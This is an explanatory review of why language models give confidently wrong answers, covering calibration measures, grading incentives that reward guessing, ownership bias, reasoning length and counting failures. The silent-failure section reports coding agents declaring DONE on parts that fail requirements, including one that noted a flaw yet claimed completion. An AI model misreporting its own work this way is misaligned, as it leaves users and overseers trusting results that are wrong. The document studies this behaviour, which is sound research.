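# Confidently wrong answers from language models and the delegation of engineering work

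## What a confidently wrong answer is and how confidence is measured

A confident error is a wrong output, whatever its cause, that a language model gives with high stated confidence or no sign of doubt. Counting gives a simple example. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked chat models how many items were in bracketed lists of words. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model from Alibaba, was right on every ten-word list in one set of 20 but on only 5% of the eleven-word lists, where it tended to answer 12. The prompt asked for a single integer, which left no room to express doubt.

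Suppose the list names 11 bolts, and the count goes into a program that spaces their holes evenly around a circle. The holes should sit about 32.7 degrees apart. If the model miscounts the bolts as 12, the program spaces the holes 30 degrees apart, runs without an error, and puts every hole after the first in the wrong place. This example is close to practice, since Qwen still miscounted when Ait Hou and colleagues asked it for the number of arguments it would pass to a tool. Newer models count much further before they fail. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave the exact length of a string of identical items, with a few exceptions, up to about 317 items. Its accuracy then collapsed over a narrow range of lengths.

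### Models, tokens and agents

A language model is a program that takes a text and calculates how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The program writes an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, treats false output as a natural result of this design, because the same statistical prediction can produce both true and false sentences.

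A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Many current models can run with this stage on or off. Dai and Fan ran 77 models both ways on the counting task. They used a median of 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps, for example by editing files and running programs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it does so "with little to no human oversight". Someone who asks a chatbot a question at least reads the answer, but an agent may compute dozens of intermediate numbers that nobody reads, and each one can be used in the next step.

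### What separates a confident error from its neighbours

Many writers, including Michael, BenShushan and colleagues in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), call any confident falsehood a hallucination. NIST prefers "confabulation" but defines it almost as broadly. *HalluClear* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, extends "hallucination" further to include misread buttons and faulty logic. In its narrow sense, "hallucination" means invented content. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives two software examples: code that calls a nonexistent library function, and an unrequested business rule that silently drops duplicate refund requests.

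Confident errors overlap with hallucinations in the narrow sense, which are invented content, but the two are not the same. A model that counts 12 words in a list of eleven and states the number without any doubt is confidently wrong, but it has invented nothing, because the whole list was in the prompt. If a model invents a function name and adds "I have not checked that this exists", it has hallucinated, but the error is not a confident one because the user has been warned.

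Errors that a model marks as uncertain differ from confidently wrong answers. If a model attaches 60% confidence to each of 40 dimensions and 24 of them prove right, its confidence was accurate even though it made 16 errors.

A system is usually considered deceptive if it gives a false answer because the answer will mislead, even though it contains information to the contrary. A wrong answer is therefore not deceptive merely because the model contains the right information. Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple statistical readout, to the internal activations of their seven main models, and recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of the cases in which the model had answered wrongly. They interpret this as a failure late in the computation, and the experiment gives no evidence that the wrong count served a purpose. NIST's statement that confabulation may leave users "misled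 or deceived" describes an effect on users and does not imply intent.

### Three signals of confidence

Token probabilities are the probabilities a model computes for each possible next token as it generates an answer. When Qwen 2.5 32B counted an eleven-word list and the researchers fixed the first digit as 1, it assigned 88.5% to a following 2 and 11.1% to a following 1, so by this measure too it was confident in the wrong answer, 12. Multiplying the token probabilities of a longer answer gives a sequence probability $p$. Because $p$ shrinks as the text grows, researchers often use $p^{1/T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Both figures measure the probability of a particular wording, so "12" and "twelve" compete for probability although they make the same claim. A chain of thought distorts the figures further. Michael and colleagues found that a phrase such as "the answer should be: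 C" in the reasoning text heavily biases the probability of the letter C in the final answer.

Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a model gives when someone asks for it. *ConfTuner* (2025) points out that the reply "Confidence: 80%" is itself a sequence of tokens. A position paper, *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), concludes that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they do. That conclusion is too sweeping if it means that stated confidence carries no information about accuracy. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to guess the age at death of a person of a given sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correlation between stated confidence and the real chance, calculated from actuarial tables,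 averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six.

Readers can infer a model's confidence from its wording, such as "I think", "highly likely", or a flat statement, without asking for a number. Wording is hard to score, however. Michael and colleagues discarded 54 replies like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because their plan assigned no value to them. Wording may also reflect a learned style of communication rather than real uncertainty, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026).

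These signals can disagree within one model, and researchers have not settled which is best. Small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) tend to state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better. For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, Michael and colleagues found stated confidence and token probabilities about equally good, with a slight edge for stated confidence. One reason for the conflict, according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), is that the ranking of the signals can change with the measurement method, even for identical answers. Some providers do not expose token probabilities (Michael and colleagues could obtain none for OpenAI's o3), so a person who delegates work usually has only the answer's wording and, on request,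 a stated number.

### Calibration and discrimination

Take $N$ answers. Let $a_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c_i$ be its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i,\qquad \text{mean confidence}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i,$$

$$\text{overconfidence}=\text{mean confidence}-\text{accuracy}.$$

Across all their question sets, Michael and colleagues measured a mean stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points.

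Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure of departures from it is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to group size $n_m$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{mean confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

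Suppose that a model gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 42 | 18 | 70% | 25 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% | 0 points |

Accuracy is 66 out of 100, or 66%. Mean confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81, so overconfidence is 0.81 − 0.66 = 0.15. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.15. All of the miscalibration is in the upper row, where 18 of the 60 answers are wrong. These 18 are the confident errors. If the 95% confidence were calibrated, only three of the 60 answers would be wrong.

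Overconfidence and ECE are equal in this example only because neither group is underconfident. If 32 of the 40 less confident answers had been right, that group's accuracy would have been 80%, overconfidence would have fallen to 0.07 and ECE would have risen to 0.23. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overconfidence measure but add up in ECE. Real models can also be overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others. In the study by Michael and colleagues, when a guess at a lifespan had to fall within one year of the truth, the models' stated confidence was 34.2% and their real chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5% and their real chance was 92.0%.

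The ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the answers. Michael and colleagues used ten equal ranges of confidence plus a separate group for answers at exactly 100%, while other researchers use groups with equal numbers of answers. Small differences between ECE figures from different papers therefore mean little.

Neither measure shows whether confidence is higher on the right answers than on the wrong ones. That property is discrimination, and its usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence; the AUROC is the share of such bets that you win. With $C^{+}$ for the confidence of the right answer and $C^{-}$ for that of the wrong one, the formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*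 (2026) counts a tie as half a win:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(C^{+}>C^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(C^{+}=C^{-}).$$

An AUROC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The 100 answers above contain 66 × 34 = 2,244 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 42 × 16 = 672 of them, and the two are tied in 42 × 18 + 24 × 16 = 1,140. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (672 + 570) / 2,244, or about 0.55.

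A model that is right on the same 66 answers but attaches 66% confidence to all 100 has an ECE of zero, because all its answers fall into one group whose accuracy and mean confidence are both 66%. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 34 wrong answers. A model can also be poorly calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones. If it attaches 90% to its 66 right answers and 80% to its 34 wrong ones, its ECE is about 0.34 and its AUROC is 1. Someone with time to check 34 answers would find every error by starting with this model's least confident answers. With the model that attaches 66% to everything, they would have to pick at random and would find about 12 errors on average.

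Some real models behave much like the constant model. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes training with few labelled examples that pulled confidence towards average accuracy, giving a low ECE but a worse AUROC. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) reports a starker case among agents that write code for mechanical parts. When given measurements of its own parts, the model qwen3.7-max succeeded on 37 of 39 attempts and stated a confidence of 1.0 whatever the outcome. Its ECE of 0.05 looks excellent, but its AUROC was 0.50. Two failures are too few for a precise estimate, but a constant confidence cannot rank answers in a larger sample either.

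### Silent failure and claim precision

An agent that has finished a job often gives no probability at all. It reports that the task is done, which is a completion claim, and the user has to decide what that claim is worth. Rodrigues and colleagues define two measures for this situation. A silent failure is work that looks valid, carries a completion claim and fails at least one requirement. In their tests it meant a part that the design software could build and display, together with the word DONE and at least one wrong property. A crash is not a silent failure, since anyone can see it, and neither is a faulty part that the agent declines to call finished. Claim precision is the share of completion claims that are true:

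$$\text{claim precision}=P(\text{all requirements met}\mid\text{completion claim}).$$

One of the silent failures was a plate from Claude Haiku 4.5 with four holes that went only 5 mm into 8 mm of material. The researchers' own grading program passed it until they added a check on hole depth. Another was a bushing, a cylindrical sleeve, made by an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2, with a 20 mm bore that ran only half the required length. The agent mentioned the short bore in its final message but still ended with DONE, at a confidence of 0.60. So a silent failure is not always a confident error in the full sense, although most were close to it, with an average stated confidence of 0.93 across all silent failures.

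Claim precision measures how far a model's DONE can be trusted, and the silent-failure rate measures how often bad work gets past a user who only opens the file. When the four models in the study had to deliver a part in a single reply, without seeing it built or measured, they claimed completion on 153 of 156 attempts. Claim precision was 64%, so 55 claims were false. In 33 of these, the code never produced a valid solid, which shows as soon as someone runs it. The other 22 were silent failures, a rate of 14%.

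The counts also imply that the agents claimed completion on 98 of the 100 attempts that succeeded and 55 of the 56 that failed, so a bare claim of completion did little to distinguish successes from failures. Treated as a confidence signal with two values, the claim has an AUROC of 0.50, the same as the model that attaches 66% confidence to every answer.

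## Why models state wrong answers without showing doubt

Developers build a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. During post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and answer questions, often by rewarding replies that people or grading programs rate highly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces many wrong answers to pretraining and argues that right-or-wrong grading then rewards models for guessing when they could say "I don't know". A peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment.

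### Errors that follow from pretraining

False training texts are one source of false answers, but Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model will produce some even if its training set contains no errors. Their proof compares writing a valid answer with the easier task of recognising one.

Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The model gives each text $x$ a probability $\hat{p}(x)$, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability of the errors. The same model can serve as a classifier that accepts $x$ as valid if $\hat{p}(x)>1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejects it otherwise. Test this classifier on a mixture, half of it valid texts from the training distribution and half of it random errors, and let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") be the share it gets wrong. Then

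$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta.$$

The factor of 2 arises because an error that the classifier accepts has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ in the model's output but makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test mixture. The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, $\delta$, is a weak measure of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to accepted texts and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could reduce its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

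Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training data. The classifier can then do no better than a coin toss, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is about one half. There are 364 wrong dates and one right date. If the model always answers with a date and $\delta$ is near zero, the bound is about $1-1/364$, so nearly every answer will be wrong.

For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues also derive a bound from the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, which is the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed. With $N$ training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

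$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{K}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows (364 for a birthday). In the authors' summary, if 20% of birthday facts occur once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong. The exact bound is slightly lower, about 18% for 100 million examples and $\delta=0$. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, since those facts appear many times in the training data. A dimension that appears in only one supplier's data sheet is more like an obscure birthday.

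Counting errors have a different cause, because the prompt contains all the information the model needs. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but the right answer is 1. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the right answer.

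Pretraining explains why models give wrong answers better than it explains why they show no doubt. A calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday should spread its probability over many dates. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The differences between the answers reveal the model's uncertainty, but someone who asks once sees only one date with no probability attached.

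The bound doesn't make such errors inevitable after post-training. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that would make none. It would use a database of known answers and a calculator, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. Its $\delta$ would be large, so it would be poorly calibrated in their sense, which concerns the probabilities of whole texts. Its stated confidence could still be accurate.

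### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average, while abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, including SWE-bench, which grades software patches by whether they pass a set of tests.

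The authors propose to write a confidence threshold $t$ into each question and to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If $p$ is the chance of being right, the average score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

Abstaining still scores 0, so answering improves the expected score only when $p$ exceeds $t$. At $t=0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2), and the guess with a 30% chance of being right scores $0.3-0.7\times3=-1.8$ on average.

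| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a 30% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast expanding an acronym incorrectly with misstating an elevator's capacity limit.

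Ordinary grading can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the newer GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini attempts almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. When the prompt states that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini guesses too, and its accuracy rises above o4-mini's.

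### Evidence and objections

In the *Nature* experiment, Kalai and colleagues asked four leading models from the second half of 2025 the SimpleQA questions, first with no mention of scoring and then with the scoring rule in the prompt. The table shows results for the models' ordinary answers and their scores when a wrong answer loses one point. The shares of wrong and missing answers can be calculated from the published scores, although rounding could shift them by a point or two.

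| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored higher when they had the rule, and they abstained more often as the threshold rose, but still not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

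The researchers then tried to reduce errors by having the model answer twice, judge whether its answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. When the prompt didn't state a rule, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the method. When the prompt stated the rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

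These results show that instructions can change how often a finished model guesses, but not that benchmarks led models to guess in the first place, because nobody trained a model under the new grading. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the original work as "entirely theoretical", and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that evaluations set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause the errors. The causal argument depends on developers choosing their data and training methods by benchmark scores, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The table is also evidence against any strong version of the argument, because Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%, even though their developers compete on many of the same benchmarks.

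Another objection concerns what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala counts a statement as true only if it is in the training distribution. If the training source is Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, including a correct hole spacing that a model worked out for a new part. The 2025 proof is less open to this objection because it allows any division of texts into valid ones and errors.

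The scoring argument explains why a model answers instead of abstaining, but it explains less well why the answer sounds certain. A grader that checks only the final number gives "12, but I'm guessing" the same mark as "12". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and abstain) leave out hedged answers, and that users rarely state a confidence threshold. The way post-training changes a model's confidence explains part of the assured tone.

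### What instruction tuning adds

Pretrained models are often well calibrated before instruction tuning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from examples of requests and suitable replies. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards preferred outputs.

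In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense (2026) separated the effect of training from that of the template by keeping an answer the same and changing only whether it appeared as the model's reply or the user's text. Across six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), three benchmarks and three ways of measuring confidence, the models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The researchers call this an "ownership bias". They found that instruction tuning was the more basic cause of the poor calibration and that the template made it worse.

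The bias was strongest for some of the wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models correctly gave these answers a confidence near zero when they came from the user, but up to 60% when they appeared as the models' own replies. For other answers, confidence looked much the same whether they were right or wrong. The researchers' remedy, which needs no retraining, is to present the model's answer as the user's text before asking how likely it is to be right. This improved calibration by up to 26%. Both 26% figures are the largest effects found, and a typical model or benchmark would show a smaller one.

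Models are also overconfident when they argue for a position. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 three-round debates between ten models from 2025 or earlier and privately asked each side for its chance of winning. Since only one side can win, the two figures should add up to about 100% and average 50%. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended by putting their chance of winning at 75% or more. When the researchers had models debate copies of themselves and told them their odds were exactly even, average confidence started at 50% and still rose to 57.1%.

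One side of a debate may be right to grow more confident as it hears weak counterarguments, but the two sides cannot both be right to do so. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, so people show the same bias, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did. Debates have no answer key, so they are a weaker guide to factual errors than the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

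### Whether longer reasoning raises confidence in wrong answers

Reasoning might make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) describes a possible mechanism called hypothesis lock-in. The first few tokens of the chain of thought favour an answer, and each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the text tends to keep supporting that answer. If stated confidence reflects how consistent the text is, it will rise with length even when the first guess was wrong. Hiremath and Hiremath add that human raters tend to prefer confident, coherent replies, which could strengthen the effect during post-training. They predict that calibration will first improve with more reasoning and then get worse.

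The paper's data don't support this. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answered 47 trick questions under four instructions, ranging from "answer directly" to a request to try several approaches and check the work. Accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with the most. Mean confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%, so overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 49 points to 25, the smallest of the four conditions. The only sign of lock-in was that some wrong answers given with complete confidence, including one about a syllogism, stayed the same after a short chain of thought.

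The study has other weaknesses. Only 574 of 1,368 replies, including those of a larger model tested without reasoning, contained a usable answer and confidence. The discarded replies may have included hedged ones, and leaving those out would inflate the average confidence. The reported ECE figures also conflict with the other results. For the longest reasoning, the paper reports an ECE of 0.015 and an overconfidence of 0.245, but ECE cannot be smaller than overconfidence on the same answers.

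Other studies disagree about length. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets sharply lowered accuracy while confidence stayed high. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that reasoning raised confidence on average but that longer chains of thought went with lower confidence. It measured the effect from token probabilities as

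$$\Delta s=s(\hat{y}\mid x,r)-s(\hat{y}\mid x),$$

where $s$ is the confidence score of the answer $\hat{y}$ to the input $x$, with and without the chain of thought $r$. The average of $\Delta s$ was positive. The authors attribute this to the way a chain of thought converges on its conclusion, which makes the answer's tokens probable before the model writes them. Michael and colleagues saw a similar effect when a phrase in the reasoning text named the answer.

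Longer reasoning could still raise confidence on any one question despite the negative correlation between the two, because harder questions tend to produce both longer reasoning and lower confidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) offers a fairer comparison because it tested the same problems with and without additional context. The added context shortened the models' reasoning, yet a larger share of problems received the maximum confidence score. The context may have had its own effect on confidence, but the result is hard to explain if longer reasoning is the main cause of high confidence.

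Some reasoning models are badly overconfident. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that confidence scores clustered around 93% to 95% whether the answer was right or wrong, and that they separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.57). The paper suggests that fluent justifications inflate the scores, but the clustering could have other causes, including instruction tuning. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared several ways of estimating confidence and found that they disagreed about which tasks produced the most confident errors. One method found the most in competition mathematics, while another, based on repeated sampling, found the most in legal questions. The evidence that longer reasoning makes overconfidence worse is weak and mixed. There is better support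 for the claim that reasoning makes a model more confident in whatever conclusion it reaches.

### Hard questions, easy questions and LifeEval

Confidence that barely changes with difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and Michael and colleagues found it in language models. In a preregistered study, meaning that they fixed their main analyses in advance, they gave six sets of questions to 11 models. Overall, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, as described earlier, but the gap varied widely between question sets. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%. On the easy sets, science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, were underconfident.

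Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, the lifespan-guessing test described earlier, which varies the difficulty but keeps the task the same. Even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average.

| Average on LifeEval | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Real chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
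| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |

The two groups guessed almost equally well, so they differed mainly in how well they judged their own guesses. In the last row, difficulty is one minus the best achievable chance of success. A value of 0 means confidence falls in step with the real chance of success, and a value near 1 means confidence hardly responds to it. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 had a value of 0.996 and stated 79.8% confidence on average, although its real chance was 53.0%. The best-calibrated model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an ECE of 0.025.

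These figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Michael and colleagues asked the chat models to write out their steps on LifeEval too, so both groups produced some reasoning text. The groups also differ in age, size and training, and the chat group includes two Llama 3.1 models and Claude Haiku 3, all from 2024. The result does show that models sold for reasoning aren't necessarily more overconfident than ordinary chat models. However, LifeEval is an unusual test because its questions indicate how difficult they are, whereas nothing similar indicates that a model has miscounted a list.

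*The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) reports that weaker models are more overconfident, much as people with little skill overrate themselves, but it is poor evidence for a general link. Most of the pattern, drawn from 24,000 trials with four models, comes from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which stated 95.7% confidence at 23.3% accuracy. Kimi K2 got only 6.6% on a test where random choice among four options would give 25%, which suggests a fault in the set-up. For two of the other models, the reported spread of confidence is larger than a scale from 0 to 100 allows. Among the three models other than Kimi K2, the most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more overconfident than Claude Haiku 4.5.

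### What has improved in newer models

Michael and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so the 88% and 79% averages may not describe current ones. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its predecessors, especially when it reasons. Some models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5, also decline to answer more often. Newer models can still make many confident errors, because they may answer more questions correctly but rarely admit ignorance on the rest.

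AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures accuracy and hallucination separately. The website Live in the Future gives hallucination rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, all models from 2026. These figures are second-hand and need care. The 86% makes sense as a share of the questions GPT-5.5 didn't get right, but not of all questions, because the site puts the model's accuracy at 57%. On that reading, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%. The site also claims that GPT-5.5 gives 1.51 wrong answers for every right one, which is impossible at 57% accuracy, and the correct ratio would be about 0.65.

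According to the same site, GPT-5.5 scored highest of the three on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability, with 60 against 57 for each of the other two, but it also had the highest hallucination rate. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how often it will decline to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

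## How models get counts and distances wrong

A model that states a wrong birthday usually lacks the fact, but a model asked for a count or a distance normally has the list, coordinates or picture in its prompt and only has to derive a number from it. Counting is simpler because it repeats a single operation, and researchers have traced some counting errors to particular layers of a network. Finding a distance takes several operations, each of which can fail separately.

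### Letters inside tokens

A language model receives a word as tokens, not letters. Software replaces each token with an identification number, and the model turns each number into a vector, a long list of values that represents the token. DEEPSEEK becomes four vectors. To count its Es, the model must have learned in training which letters each token contains, and it then has to add up the Es across the tokens.

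Even small models learn much of this spelling. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on how often a given letter occurs in a word. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right a third of the time, and the pretrained models did about that well. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered 1 whatever the word, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

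Linear probes could nevertheless recover the letter counts from the models' activations, the values that each layer passes to the next. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe recovered the count for a single token with more than 90% accuracy in the early layers, and the count for a whole word with more than 80%. Accuracy dropped below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Datta and colleagues then converted each layer's activations into answer probabilities, as if the model had stopped at that layer. Parts of the last two layers shifted about a fifth of the probability away from the right count. This analysis covered only questions that the models had answered incorrectly, where the probability has to end up on a wrong answer, so it is better evidence of where the failure occurs than of why.

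All these models had to answer in one step, so they could not spell the word out first, as DeepSeek-R1 did.

### Counting identical items

Writing down running totals doesn't help a model count a long row of identical items, such as "a, a, a, ...". If the model wrote "50 so far" partway through, it couldn't find its place again, because nothing in the string marks the fiftieth item. It has to carry the running total in its activations.

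Dai and Fan chose this task because it is the simplest one they could find with both properties. They asked 205 models how many times a letter occurs in such a string, once for every length from 1 upwards with a ceiling of 3,000, and told the models to return only an integer. They define a model's counting capacity as the length $\tau$ that best divides its answers into a mostly right stretch and a mostly wrong one. If $x_n$ is 1 when the answer at length $n$ is exact and 0 when it isn't, $\tau$ maximises

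$$\sum_{n\le\tau}\log\left[p_1^{x_n}(1-p_1)^{1-x_n}\right]+\sum_{n>\tau}\log\left[p_2^{x_n}(1-p_2)^{1-x_n}\right],\qquad p_1>\tfrac12>p_2,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of exact answers before and after the boundary. An isolated slip therefore doesn't end the count. The researchers accept a boundary only if two rates explain the answers better than one, after a penalty for the extra parameters.

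Every model with a measurable counting capacity lost count abruptly, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range one tenth the size of that capacity, so a model with a capacity of 100 would go from mostly right to mostly wrong within about ten items. From the earliest to the latest release years, the median capacity grew 1.6-fold, while the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, grew about 80-fold. The median model lost count after 0.045% of its context window.

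The researchers measured ten models again, five times each. Eight of them appear below.

| Model | Counting capacity | Range over five repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89–100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 96–114 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 101–103 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 159–179 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 209–216 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 | 328–341 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 320 | 370–424 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | 348–370 |

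These repeats began at 80% of the first capacity or later, so they could not detect an earlier failure. Scans that started at short lengths varied more, and a single scan could differ from the others by 20% to 30%. The larger gaps in the table are much larger than this variation. Claude Sonnet 5 counts less than a third as far as the older Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol counts less than half as far as GPT-5.4, so a newer version isn't necessarily better at counting.

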